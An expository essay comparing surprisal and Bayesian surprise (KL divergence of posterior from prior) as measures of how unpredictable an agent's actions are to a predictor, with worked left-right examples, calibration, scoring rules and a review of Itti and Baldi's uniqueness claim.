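# Bayesian surprise as a measure of how unpredictable an agent's actions are

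## How a predictor's beliefs about an agent change

Bayesian surprise measures how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs. Itti and Baldi used it in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention* to predict where people look while watching videos, but it also applies to observations of an agent's actions. For example, if someone is trying to guess a chess player's next move, Bayesian surprise expresses as a number how much seeing the move changes that person's beliefs.

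The agent acts, and the predictor holds beliefs about the agent and watches what it does. Either could be a person, an animal or a machine, and the mathematics is the same in every case. Several formulas could measure how unpredictable the agent's actions are to the predictor, and all of them start from the predictor's beliefs.

### Beliefs as probabilities

A predictor seldom knows what an agent will do next, but she usually thinks some actions are more likely than others. Bayesian epistemology studies how strongly people ought to believe things and how evidence ought to change those beliefs. It represents the strength of a belief as a number between 0 and 1, called a credence or degree of belief. A predictor who is 80% confident that the agent will go left has a credence of 0.8 that it will.

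Betting is one way to give such a number a meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives a simple version: if your credence in a claim is 0.8, then 80 dollars is an acceptable price for a ticket that pays 100 dollars if the claim is true. The same idea supports an argument that credences ought to obey the rules of probability. Suppose a predictor has a credence of 0.75 that the agent will go left and 0.30 that it will not. She will pay 75 dollars for a 100-dollar ticket on "left" and 30 dollars for a 100-dollar ticket on "not left". Exactly one ticket pays out, so she spends 105 dollars to get 100 back, whatever the agent does. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and a predictor whose credences in the two outcomes sum to 1 avoids this one.

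The betting story only roughly describes what a credence is, since a person who hates gambling may refuse a cheap ticket on something she firmly believes. Most Bayesians still accept the rules: credences are never negative, credences in a full list of mutually exclusive possibilities sum to 1, and the credence in any claim is the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true.

A predictor normally bases her expectations about an agent's next action on hypotheses about what sort of agent it is. Each hypothesis is one possible account of how the agent acts, and it assigns a probability to every available action.

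Suppose an agent goes left or right each turn, and a predictor has two hypotheses about it. Under "mostly left", the agent goes left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1 on every turn, regardless of what it did before. Under "mostly right", these probabilities are swapped. Before she sees the agent do anything, the predictor gives each hypothesis a credence of 0.5. These credences are her prior.

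This predictor does not know which hypothesis is true, and even if she did, she could not be sure of the next action, because a "mostly left" agent goes right one time in ten. To get her credence that the agent will go left, she multiplies the probability of left under each hypothesis by her credence in that hypothesis and adds the results: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. She therefore considers left and right equally likely on the first turn, as she would for a fair coin, although each of her hypotheses strongly favors one direction.

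Bayesians disagree about what makes one prior better than another. Subjective Bayesians allow any prior that obeys the rules of probability, so they would see no mistake in a predictor starting out 99% sure of "mostly left". Objective Bayesians also want priors to be free from bias, which they take to mean, roughly, spreading credence evenly unless there is a reason not to. This rule, called the Principle of Indifference, gives each hypothesis in the left-right example a prior of 0.5, but it has long been controversial.

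### Updating on one action

After the agent goes left, the predictor should be more confident in the hypothesis "mostly left", and the standard Bayesian rule, conditionalization, determines by how much. She first sets her credence to zero in every possibility that the observation rules out. Then she multiplies her remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1.

A possibility in this example is a hypothesis together with an action, which makes four of them:

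| Possibility | Before the action | After dropping "right" | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly left, goes left | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Mostly left, goes right | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly right, goes left | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Mostly right, goes right | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

The probabilities of the two surviving possibilities add up to 0.5, so the predictor multiplies each by 2 to make them sum to 1. She ends with a credence of 0.9 in "mostly left" and 0.1 in "mostly right". These credences are her posterior, and they become her prior when the agent moves again.

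The probabilities of two possibilities are multiplied by the same factor if the observation is true in both, because the observation then gives no reason to favor one over the other. Before the agent moved, "the agent mostly goes left, and goes left this time" was nine times as probable as "the agent mostly goes right, and goes left this time", and it still is after the agent goes left.

Bayes' rule gets to the same place in one line. Write h for a hypothesis, a for the action the predictor saw, and P(a | h) for the probability of the action if the hypothesis is true. Then:

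P(h | a) = P(a | h) × P(h) / P(a)

Here P(h) is the prior, P(h | a) is the posterior, and P(a) is the weighted sum from before, which is the predictor's overall credence that the action would happen. For "mostly left" this gives 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.9.

The predictor multiplies her prior credence in each hypothesis by the fraction P(a | h) / P(a). If the action was more likely under a hypothesis than she thought it was overall, the fraction is above 1 and her credence in that hypothesis rises. In the example, the fraction is 1.8 for "mostly left" and 0.2 for "mostly right". If the action had been equally likely under both hypotheses, both fractions would have been 1 and she would have learned nothing about which was true.

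The fraction also explains why a result that a theory entails should raise a scientist's confidence in the theory more when she expected the result less. Einstein's general theory of relativity entails that a massive body such as the Sun bends light, and Arthur Eddington's expeditions observed this effect during the eclipse of 1919. Since the theory entailed the result, P(a | h) was 1 and the fraction was 1 / P(a). A physicist who had given the result a credence of 0.5 should have doubled her confidence in the theory. One who had given it 0.1 should have increased hers tenfold. For her credences to be consistent, the second physicist must have started with a credence in the theory of 0.1 or less.

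### Surprisal, entropy and KL divergence

Three quantities from information theory turn these credences into candidate measures of surprise. The simplest is surprisal, which some authors call Shannon surprise. It depends only on the probability that the predictor gave to the action that occurred:

surprisal of a = −log₂ P(a)

Surprisal measures how unexpected an action was. It is 0 for an action the predictor was certain of, and it grows without limit as the probability the predictor assigned to the action approaches 0. Surprisal uses a logarithm so that the scores of independent events add up. The probability of two independent events both happening is the product of their probabilities, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum of their surprisals.

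Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. An outcome with probability one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with probability one quarter has 2 bits, and one with probability one eighth has 3 bits. In the left-right example, the predictor gave "left" a probability of 0.5, so "left" had a surprisal of 1 bit.

Surprisal belongs to a single outcome. Entropy is its average over all the outcomes a probability distribution allows, with each outcome weighted by its own probability:

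H(P) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

where Σ means the sum over every outcome x. Entropy is a measure of how uncertain someone with those probabilities is before she finds out what happened. Claude Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, gave it this role, and he also showed that it follows from three fairly modest requirements. The measure should change smoothly as the probabilities change. Among equally likely outcomes, it should be larger when there are more of them. And it should not matter whether a choice happens all at once or in stages.

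The last requirement is the least obvious. Take an agent that goes left with probability 1/2, straight on with probability 1/3 and right with probability 1/6. The same choice can be split into two stages. The agent first decides whether to go left, with probability 1/2, and if it doesn't, it goes straight on with probability 2/3 or right with probability 1/3. The first stage has an entropy of 1 bit. The second has about 0.92 bits but only happens half the time, so the total is about 1.46 bits, the same as the formula gives for the three actions directly. Entropy is the only measure that meets all three requirements, up to the choice of unit. Shannon did not rely heavily on this result, and thought the real justification for his definitions was what followed from them.

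Entropy is zero only when one outcome is certain, and for a given number of outcomes it is highest when they are all equally likely. The predictor's prior of 0.5 and 0.5 has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two hypotheses. Her posterior of 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.469 bits.

The remaining quantity compares two distributions over the same outcomes. It is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, after the statisticians Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, who introduced it in 1951. The KL divergence of P from Q is:

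D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x) / Q(x))

If outcomes follow P but someone predicts them with Q, the KL divergence is how much higher her surprisal is, on average, than if she had used P.

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Individual terms in the sum can be negative, but they never outweigh the positive ones, because predicting with the true probabilities gives the lowest possible average surprisal.

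To find out how far the agent's first move shifted the predictor's beliefs, put her posterior in the place of P and her prior in the place of Q:

0.9 × log₂ (0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂ (0.1 / 0.5) = 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.531 bits

KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order matters. With the same four numbers, the divergence of the prior from the posterior is 0.737 bits. This asymmetry is one reason to call it a divergence and not a distance. It also complicates using KL divergence to measure surprise, because anyone doing so has to choose a direction.

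The KL divergence of 0.531 bits equals the drop in the predictor's entropy, from 1 bit to 0.469, because her prior was even. The two are not equal in general. An action can leave a predictor less certain than she was before, which raises her entropy, but the KL divergence is still positive.

So a single move to the left has a surprisal of 1 bit and produces a KL divergence of 0.531 bits. Where is the other 0.469? *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain*, a paper on the emotions that accompany inquiry, gives an identity that accounts for it. Rearranging Bayes' rule and taking logarithms gives, for each hypothesis:

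−log₂ P(a) = log₂ (P(h | a) / P(h)) − log₂ P(a | h)

The left side is the surprisal. The first term on the right measures how much the credence in h changed, and the second is the surprisal the action would have had for someone who knew that h was true. The two terms are 0.848 and 0.152 bits for "mostly left" and −2.322 and 3.322 bits for "mostly right", so they sum to 1 bit in each case. Averaging over the hypotheses, weighted by posterior credence, turns the first term into the KL divergence, 0.531 bits, and the second into 0.469 bits, the part of the surprisal from which the predictor learned nothing about which kind of agent she was watching.

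All these numbers depend on the predictor as well as the action. A predictor who started out 99% sure of "mostly left" would have given the same move a probability of 0.892. Its surprisal would be about 0.16 bits for her, and the KL divergence of her posterior from her prior would be only about 0.009 bits. Itti and Baldi treat this dependence on the predictor as essential to any definition of surprise. They also treat some uncertainty as essential, whether from randomness, missing information or limits on how much the observer can compute.

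On one view, an action is surprising if it was improbable, so surprisal is the right measure. Itti and Baldi hold that an observation is surprising if it changes the observer's beliefs, and they measure surprise by the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) applies this measure to agents. It treats surprise as a sign that the agent is more intelligent than the predictor, with the amount of surprise roughly proportional to the difference in intelligence.

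## The view that an action is surprising if it was improbable

An agent is unpredictable to someone if it keeps doing things she thought unlikely. Surprisal measures how unlikely she thought each action was, so the natural measure of the agent's unpredictability over a long run of actions is its average surprisal per action. The case for this view is strong, partly because the view requires so little of the predictor.

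### Why the measure is a logarithm

Many formulas give a higher score to a less probable action. *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) starts with the simplest, 1 divided by the probability, and rejects it because its scores do not add up over independent events. Two independent actions with probability 1/4 would score 4 each, for a total of 8, but the pair has a probability of 1/16 and would score 16.

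Galvin (2014), in *Three tutorial lectures on entropy and counting*, lists five conditions that a measure of surprise might reasonably meet. An event that is certain to happen scores 0, less probable events score higher, the score changes continuously with the probability, the scores of independent events add up, and an event with probability 1/2 scores 1. The only measure that meets all five is −log₂ p, where p is the probability of the event.

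Additivity and the score of 1 at probability 1/2 determine the score at many other probabilities. Two independent events with probability 1/2 have a joint probability of 1/4, so an event with probability 1/4 must score 2. By the same reasoning, an event with probability 1/8 must score 3. Two independent events with probability 0.707 have a joint probability of 1/2, so each must score 0.5. Repeating these steps fixes the score at probabilities as close together as we like, and since the score cannot jump, this also fixes it at every probability in between.

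An agent's actions are usually not independent from the predictor's point of view, because she learns something about the next action from each one. If she updates between actions, their surprisals still sum to the surprisal of the whole sequence. In the left-right example, the first "left" had a surprisal of 1 bit. After updating, the predictor gives a second "left" a probability of 0.82, so its surprisal is 0.286 bits. The total is 1.286 bits, which is also the surprisal of "left, left" as a single event with probability 0.41.

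Galvin's argument also rests on the assumption that surprise depends only on how probable the event was. Anyone who thinks surprise is about changed beliefs will reject that assumption.

### Surprisal as a score for forecasts

Surprisal is also a good way to grade predictors. A scoring rule grades a forecast once the outcome is known. *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) defines a scoring rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. Surprisal is a proper scoring rule on which lower scores are better.

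*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that scoring a predictor by the bare probability she gave to what happened can reward her for misreporting her beliefs. Suppose she thinks the agent will go left with probability 0.9. If she reports 0.9, her average score is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If she claims to be certain of "left", her average score is 0.9. If she is penalized by surprisal instead, claiming certainty gives her an infinite expected penalty, because the agent might go right, and she does best by reporting exactly 0.9.

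Other proper rules also depend on the probabilities of things that did not happen. Suppose an agent can go left, straight on or right, and it goes left. One predictor had assigned these options probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and another had assigned 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Surprisal is 1 bit for both predictors because both gave left a probability of 0.5, but the quadratic score, which is based on squared errors, favors the second. When there are more than two outcomes, surprisal is essentially the only proper rule that depends solely on the probability of the actual outcome. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) recommends always including it when evaluating forecasts, partly because its values have a direct meaning in bits.

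This measure heavily penalizes a predictor who was nearly certain that an action wouldn't happen. If she gave the action one chance in a million, her penalty is about 20 bits, compared with about 10 for one chance in a thousand. If she thought it impossible, her penalty is infinite. This suits anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities.

Surprisal depends only on the forecast, so it can be calculated even for predictors whose hypotheses nobody could write down, such as a bookmaker or someone with a hunch. On the first turn, the predictor in the left-right example makes the same forecast as someone who is sure that the agent is tossing a fair coin. The move therefore has the same surprisal for both, although only the predictor in the example can learn anything from it.

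### The agent's part and the predictor's part

Average surprisal splits into a part that comes from the agent and a part that comes from the predictor's mistakes. Write p(a) for the probability with which the agent really takes action a, and q(a) for the probability the predictor gives it. The actions occur at the rates p, but she scores them with q:

average surprisal = −Σ p(a) log₂ q(a)

Since log₂ q(a) equals log₂ p(a) minus log₂ (p(a) / q(a)), this becomes:

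average surprisal = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a) + Σ p(a) log₂ (p(a) / q(a))

The sum that involves only p is the agent's entropy. The other sum is the KL divergence of the agent's true action probabilities from the predictor's, or the prediction gap for short.

Suppose an agent goes left with probability 0.9, but a predictor gives that action a probability of 0.7. The predictor's surprisal is 0.515 bits when the agent goes left and 1.737 bits when it goes right, so her average surprisal is 0.9 × 0.515 + 0.1 × 1.737 = 0.637 bits. This average is the sum of the agent's entropy, 0.469 bits, and the prediction gap, 0.168 bits.

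In data compression, average surprisal is the number of bits per item needed to store data with a code designed for the wrong probabilities, as *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) explains. A record of 1,000 of this agent's moves would take about 637 bits in a code built on the predictor's forecast and about 469 in the best possible code. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) describes the difference as the penalty for using the wrong machine, and *Information Theoretic Resources in Quantum Theory* (2013) interprets it as the information someone gains by learning the true probabilities.

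The agent's behavior accounts for 0.469 bits, the lowest average surprise that any forecast can achieve if it is the same every turn. The other 0.168 bits come from the predictor's error, and she could eliminate them by forecasting 0.9. How much of the surprise is due to the agent depends on what the predictor can see. If the agent goes right exactly when a light comes on, the entropy is zero for someone who can see the light.

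A predictor can measure average surprisal by recording her forecasts and the agent's actions. But to separate the part due to the agent's randomness from the part due to her own errors, she needs the agent's true probabilities, which she usually lacks. She therefore can't tell from a high average alone whether the agent is erratic or she has misunderstood it.

### Using surprisal to change one's mind about an agent

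In *Satisficing Mentalizing*, Pöppel and Kopp (2019) used accumulated surprisal as a cue that an observer has misunderstood someone. They studied theory of mind, the ability to infer what others want and believe from what they do. They collected 687 completed paths from people who steered a figure through six small mazes online.

Participants moved through mazes in three conditions. In one, they saw the whole maze and a single exit. In another, they saw the whole maze and four exits and had to find the one of a given color, but an exit's color stayed hidden until that exit came into view. In the third, they saw the exit but only the part of the maze within three squares of their figure. Over 83% of paths were within 20% of the shortest length when participants could see everything, compared with about 32% when the walls were hidden and under 8% when the exit colors were hidden.

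Pöppel and Kopp then built computer models that predicted each step from the path so far. In every model, people usually take the step that brings them closest to where they think their goal is. The full model included every combination of four goals, 24 arrangements of the exits and two states of knowledge about the walls. Three specialized models each fixed some of these in advance, and in the simplest, the walker knew both the maze and the location of the exit.

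A "switching" model began with that simplest assumption and added up the surprisal of the walker's steps. Someone who knows where the exit is rarely walks away from it, so the total soon grew large if the walker was searching for it. When the total passed a threshold, the model checked which specialized model best explained the path so far and switched to it. It also raised the threshold by half to avoid constant rechecking.

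The switching model had the lowest average surprisal, at 34.2 per path. The full model had 43.7, and the specialized models used alone had between 45.6 and 49.0. Switching was also much faster, averaging 2.6 milliseconds per path against 33.2 for the full model. The full model had higher surprisal than the switching model because it allowed for so many possibilities that its predictions were rarely confident.

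The standard deviations are about as large as these averages. When participants were looking for a color, the switching model and the full model scored almost the same, 48.8 and 48.9. The scoring may also have helped the switching model. Pöppel and Kopp mention that its total equals that of whichever model it ends up with, so its bad predictions before a switch seem not to count against it.

The project also exposed a weakness of surprisal. If two steps are equally good, a sensible model gives each a probability of at most 0.5, so the walker's step has a surprisal of at least 1 bit even though nothing odd has happened. In an open maze with many equally short routes, these bits add up. Since surprisal is never negative, the total can pass the threshold just because the path is long.

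Pöppel and Kopp therefore also tried a measure that Macedo, Reisenzein and Cardoso (2004), in *Modeling Forms of Surprise in Artificial Agents*, had used to explain data from people. It compares the action with the most probable alternative:

surprise = log (1 + P_max − P(a))

Here P_max is the probability of the action the predictor thought most likely. If two steps are equally likely, either one scores 0. If the predictor gives "left" a probability of 0.7 and "right" 0.3, going left scores 0 and going right scores log₂ 1.4, or 0.485 bits.

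This removes the penalty for having alternatives, but also the reward for honest forecasts. A predictor who always gave every action the same probability would never be surprised, however little she knew. In the maze study, the measure used made little difference to how the models compared. Switching did at least as well as the full model on 85% of paths by surprisal and on 73% by the alternative measure.

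### Calibration

Another way to deal with equally likely alternatives is to keep surprisal and compare it with the amount the predictor expected. A predictor who assigns probability 0.7 to "left" expects a surprisal of 0.515 bits with probability 0.7 and 1.737 bits with probability 0.3, for an average of 0.881 bits, which is the entropy of her forecast. With two equally likely steps, she expects 1 bit and either step gives 1 bit, so neither is more surprising than she expected.

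A predictor is calibrated if events she gives a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Because outcomes occur at the rates she states, her average surprisal equals the average entropy of her forecasts, which is the surprisal she expects on average.

For the agent that goes left with probability 0.9, four predictors would fare as follows, in bits:

| Forecast for "left" | Expected surprisal | Actual average surprisal | Prediction gap |
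|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.531 |
| 0.7 | 0.881 | 0.637 | 0.168 |
| 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.081 | 0.677 | 0.208 |

The predictor who assigns a probability of 0.7 is underconfident and gets less surprisal than she expected, while the one who assigns 0.99 is overconfident and gets more than eight times as much as she expected.

A predictor that forecasts 0.5 passes this test even if it isn't calibrated. In *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) call such a forecast a blind spot. Its score is the same whatever happens, so the predictor's estimate of that score must be right.

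A predictor can be perfectly calibrated without understanding the agent. Suppose an agent strictly alternates between left and right, and a predictor gives each direction a probability of 0.5 on every move. She is perfectly calibrated, and her surprise is 1 bit per move, just as she expects. All of that surprise is prediction gap, because someone who knew the pattern could predict every move.

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, ran a version of this test on language models with up to about 70 billion parameters. They compared each model's average surprisal on human-written text with its entropy when generating its own text. The two should match, but entropy rose as the models generated longer texts, while surprisal on human text stayed flat or fell slightly. They attribute this to small errors that accumulate as a model continues from its own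 output. Larger models were hardly better on encyclopedia articles and stories, and moderately better on computer code.

### Rare actions that teach nothing

The main objection to surprisal is that a predictor can learn nothing from a very improbable action. Itti and Baldi describe an observation that is very improbable under both of the only two hypotheses being considered. It is an outlier, but it doesn't help in choosing between the hypotheses, so Itti and Baldi count it as a false alarm.

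Suppose the left-right agent can also stand still, and does so with probability 0.001 under both "mostly left" and "mostly right". Standing still then has a surprisal of almost 10 bits, about ten times that of the first move to the left. But it leaves the predictor's credences at 0.5 and 0.5, so she learns far less about the agent from it than from the move to the left.

Itti and Baldi criticize methods that use only the best hypothesis, whereas surprisal uses the predictor's overall probability for the action, averaged over hypotheses. They argue that averaging only moves the problem elsewhere. In this example, averaging makes no difference because both hypotheses give the action the same probability.

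Defenders of surprisal can reply that she did fail to foresee the action, and that predicting an agent differs from learning about it. They can add that 10 bits of surprisal may be a reason to doubt both hypotheses and look for a third, much as the switching model did in the mazes. This makes sense if her list of hypotheses is incomplete. But if the agent really does stand still once in a thousand turns, she already had its probability right, and there is no better hypothesis to find.

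## The view that an action is surprising if it changes beliefs

Itti and Baldi wrote in 2009 that an observation, however rare, is surprising only if it substantially changes the observer's beliefs. When the agent stands still, the predictor's beliefs about it don't change, so by this definition she has seen nothing surprising.

Written out for an agent's action, their measure is:

Bayesian surprise of a = Σ P(h | a) log₂ (P(h | a) / P(h))

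The sum is over the hypotheses, and an integral replaces it if they form a continuous range.

The logarithm in each term counts how many times the credence in h doubled. Itti and Baldi call one doubling a "wow", which is the same size as a bit but named separately to show that it counts changes in belief. In the left-right example, the agent's first move to the left produced 0.848 wows for "mostly left" and −2.322 for "mostly right". Their average, weighted by the posterior, is the 0.531 bits from before.

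The predictor now has a credence of 0.9 in "mostly left". Her next observation could go either way:

| Action | Credence in "mostly left" | Surprisal (bits) | Bayesian surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First move: left | 0.5 to 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Second move: left | 0.9 to 0.988 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Second move: right | 0.9 to 0.5 | 2.47 | 0.74 |

Another "left" mostly confirms what she thought, but after a "right" she again has no idea which kind of agent she is watching, as at the start. Her entropy rises from 0.469 bits to 1 bit, so she is less certain than before, but the Bayesian surprise is large because her beliefs have changed a great deal.

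Being more confident does not always make her more surprised when she is wrong. If she starts out 99% sure of "mostly left", "right" has a surprisal of 3.21 bits. But after seeing it she is still 92% sure of "mostly left", so her Bayesian surprise is only 0.15 bits. She treats the move as an exception of the kind she expects one time in ten. Many people would say she should be more surprised than someone with weaker opinions, and this intuition has led some researchers to propose corrected measures.

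### Where the measure came from

Statisticians were measuring how much people learn from data long before anyone called it surprise. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, adapted Shannon's work to experiments. His measure starts from a prior over the unknown quantity, and he applied it to the design of experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to make a decision. Watching an agent's next move is an experiment in this sense, where the result is the move and the unknown quantity is the kind of agent.

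Lindley scored a single result by how much it lowered the experimenter's entropy, and an experiment by the average score of its possible results. For single results, this can differ a lot from Bayesian surprise. When the agent goes right after going left, the predictor's entropy rises by 0.531 bits, so the move scores −0.531 on Lindley's measure and 0.737 on Itti and Baldi's. But the averages agree. Before the second move, the predictor gives "left" a probability of 0.82 and "right" 0.18:

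average fall in entropy = 0.82 × 0.374 − 0.18 × 0.531 = 0.211 bits

average Bayesian surprise = 0.82 × 0.096 + 0.18 × 0.737 = 0.211 bits

The two averages are equal for any prior and any set of hypotheses, and their shared value is called mutual information. Lindley's measure is therefore a forerunner of the surprise a predictor should expect before the agent moves, but it gives a different value for the surprise of the move itself. *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010) describes Lindley's measure as widely used for developing priors, models and experimental designs.

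In *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995) rewarded a simulated learner for learning. The learner explored an environment where the same action could lead to different states. It estimated the probabilities of these states by counting how often each one followed each action, and it got a reward whenever a new observation changed its estimates. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then steered it toward the places where it had been learning most.

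In one test, nine of ten states behaved predictably and the tenth was random, so a good explorer had to find the tenth state and keep returning to it. After 1,024 trials, the learner's estimates were more than 20 times as far from the truth as those of a random explorer, but after 262,144 trials they were about a third as far. In a version with 100 states, the learner needed 26 million steps to come close to a full picture of the environment, compared with 1.6 billion for random exploration.

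Storck and colleagues tried three rewards, each based on a different measure of how much an estimate had changed. One was the KL divergence of the new probabilities from the old. The other two, the change in entropy and the change in the probabilities themselves, worked better, and the published results come from them.

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, later described the 1995 reward as the relative entropy between the learner's prior and posterior, and added that Baldi and Itti had called this approach "Bayesian surprise" in 2005. The two measures are closely related, but the 1995 reward compares forecasts of the next state before and after an observation, while Bayesian surprise compares credences in hypotheses. Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, list the two separately among 18 definitions of surprise. They call the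 change in forecasts "postdictive surprise", a name that Kolossa and colleagues introduced in 2015.

After the first "left", the predictor's forecast for "left" goes from 0.5 to 0.82. The KL divergence of the new forecast from the old is 0.32 bits, compared with 0.53 bits for her credences in the hypotheses. The gap can be wider. Suppose a predictor thinks that an agent always goes left, always goes right or tosses a coin every turn, with credences of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. If she sees it go left and then right, she becomes certain that it tosses a coin. Her Bayesian surprise from the two moves together is 1 bit, but her forecast for the next move is 50-50, just as it was before she saw either move.

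*A Computational Theory of Surprise* (Baldi, 2002) built a general theory of surprise on the change in beliefs. Baldi objected that Shannon's measure leaves out what data mean to the person who receives them. The genome of the AIDS virus, a string of about 10,000 letters, matters enormously to a biologist and hardly at all to a layman, and Baldi argued that this could be so even if both gave the string the same probability. The first "left" is a simple example. Its surprisal is the same for the predictor as for someone convinced that the agent is tossing a fair coin, but its Bayesian surprise is 0.53 bits for the predictor and zero for the other person.

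Baldi originally defined surprise as the divergence of the prior from the posterior. Itti and Baldi reversed the order in 2005 and tested the measure against data on where people look. Baldi and Itti (2010), in *Of bits and wows*, brought the theory together with a neural network that computes surprise in images and videos.

### Is it the only consistent definition?

Itti and Baldi call their definition of surprise the "only consistent" one under minimal assumptions. They start from the claims that surprise requires uncertainty and depends on the observer.

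Itti and Baldi then appeal to a result from probability theory, that degrees of belief meeting a few reasonable conditions must follow the rules of probability and be updated with Bayes' rule. They infer that any consistent definition of surprise must use probabilities and involve both the prior and the posterior. They add that KL divergence is the best way to compare the two.

Probability theory supports only part of this view, namely representing beliefs as probabilities and updating them by Bayes' rule. Even this part is disputed. Lindley thought that a theory of the information in an experiment seemed to need Bayesian ideas, while *The theory of Information and statistical inference. I* sets out to build one without assigning probabilities to hypotheses.

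Even if we grant all the Bayesian premises, they don't establish that surprise is a comparison of prior with posterior. Surprisal also requires uncertainty and depends on the observer, because P(a) is an average over her hypotheses, weighted by her prior. A predictor can use surprisal without breaking any rule of probability. To rule it out, Itti and Baldi need the further premise that being surprised means changing one's beliefs, which anyone who prefers surprisal will deny.

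The claim that surprise requires uncertainty also fits their formula less neatly than it seems to. They list randomness as one source of uncertainty, but an action can have Bayesian surprise only if the predictor is uncertain about the hypotheses. Suppose she is certain that the agent is "mostly left". She still can't be sure of its next move, and a "right" has a surprisal of 3.32 bits for her. Its Bayesian surprise is zero, because she has no other hypothesis to shift her credence to.

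Baldi acknowledged that using KL divergence was a choice. In 2002 he first defined surprise as a distance between prior and posterior, without specifying which distance. He then chose KL divergence for what he called well-known theoretical reasons, and the one he named is that the result does not depend on how we label the hypotheses. For example, the divergence is the same whether we describe an agent by its chance of going left or by the odds of its going left. This is a good property for a measure of surprise, since switching from chances to odds should not make anyone more surprised.

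Other measures have this property too. One is total variation distance, which for two hypotheses is the size of the change in the credence in either of them. It is 0.4 for the first "left", when the credence in "mostly left" rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and also 0.4 for a "right" on the next move, when the credence falls back to 0.5. KL divergence is 0.53 bits for the first move and 0.74 bits for the second. So someone who thinks that giving up a belief should be exactly as surprising as forming it has a reason to prefer total variation, and this preference is compatible with being a good Bayesian.

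KL divergence does have the advantage of being additive when a predictor watches two unrelated agents. If each agent first moves left, the KL divergences for the two agents add up to 2 × 0.531 = 1.062 bits, which is also the KL divergence for her beliefs about the pair. Total variation is 0.4 for each agent, which adds up to 0.8, but it is 0.56 for the pair. Additivity also favored the logarithm in surprisal. Here it rules out some measures but doesn't single out KL divergence, because the Rényi divergences are also additive and don't depend on labels either.

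Another way to choose a measure is by what the news is worth to someone. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, call a measure of information valid if it equals the value of a piece of news in some decision problem. They characterize all the valid measures, and there are many. Each has a corresponding measure of uncertainty, and the average amount of information equals the average fall in that uncertainty.

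KL divergence corresponds to entropy. It is the value of the news to a predictor who must state her credences in the hypotheses and receives a penalty equal to the surprisal of the true one. If the penalty is a squared error instead, the value of the news is the sum of the squared changes in her credences, which is 0.32 both for the first "left" and for the "right" that reverses it. *On the Structure of Information* (2024) reaches a similar result for uncertainty in general, where using message length as the loss leads to Shannon's measures and using squared error leads to variance.

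Duersch and Catanach make a more favorable case for KL divergence. In *Generalizing information to the evolution of rational belief*, they start from first principles, treat information as change in belief, and derive KL divergence. But their theory also yields Lindley's measure and several others, so it does not single out one of them as surprise. In *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, Ginebra (2007) writes that statisticians have not agreed on a single measure of the information in an experiment either, and proposes a minimal set of requirements that all such measures should meet.

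I would weaken the uniqueness claim to say that a Bayesian who already thinks of surprise as a change in beliefs has good reasons to measure it by KL divergence. In 2010 Baldi and Itti themselves called the measure "natural", which is much easier to defend than calling it unique.

### Surprising actions have to be improbable

Although the two views disagree about what surprise is, their measures are closely connected. The surprisal of the first "left" split into 0.531 bits of Bayesian surprise and a remainder of 0.469. The same split works for every action, and rearranging it gives:

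Bayesian surprise = −log₂ P(a) − Σ P(h | a) × (−log₂ P(a | h))

In words, Bayesian surprise is the surprisal minus the posterior average of each hypothesis's own surprisal.

The "right" that follows a "left" has a surprisal of 2.474 bits. Its surprisal would be 3.322 bits for someone certain of "mostly left" and 0.152 bits for someone certain of "mostly right". After seeing the "right", the predictor considers the two equally likely, so the average of these surprisals is 1.737 bits. The Bayesian surprise is the difference, 2.474 − 1.737 = 0.737 bits, as before.

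When the agent chooses from a list of separate actions, no action has a probability above 1, so an action's surprisal under any hypothesis is at least zero. The quantity subtracted from surprisal is therefore never negative, and Bayesian surprise never exceeds surprisal. This can fail for continuous observations, such as the exact moment the agent moves, because probability densities can be greater than 1. The result also depends on taking the divergence of the posterior from the prior, not the reverse.

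An action with a Bayesian surprise of 5 bits must therefore have had a probability of at most 1/32. If an action greatly changes a predictor's beliefs, she must have thought it unlikely. But an unlikely action may not change her beliefs much, as in the example of the agent that stands still.

At the other extreme, surprisal and Bayesian surprise are equal if every hypothesis that survives had given the action a probability of 1. Suppose a predictor thinks that the agent either always goes left or always goes right, with even credences. The first "left" has a surprisal of 1 bit, and its Bayesian surprise is also 1 bit because it settles which hypothesis is true. The two measures are always equal for a predictor who thinks the agent is following a fixed plan and is only unsure which one.

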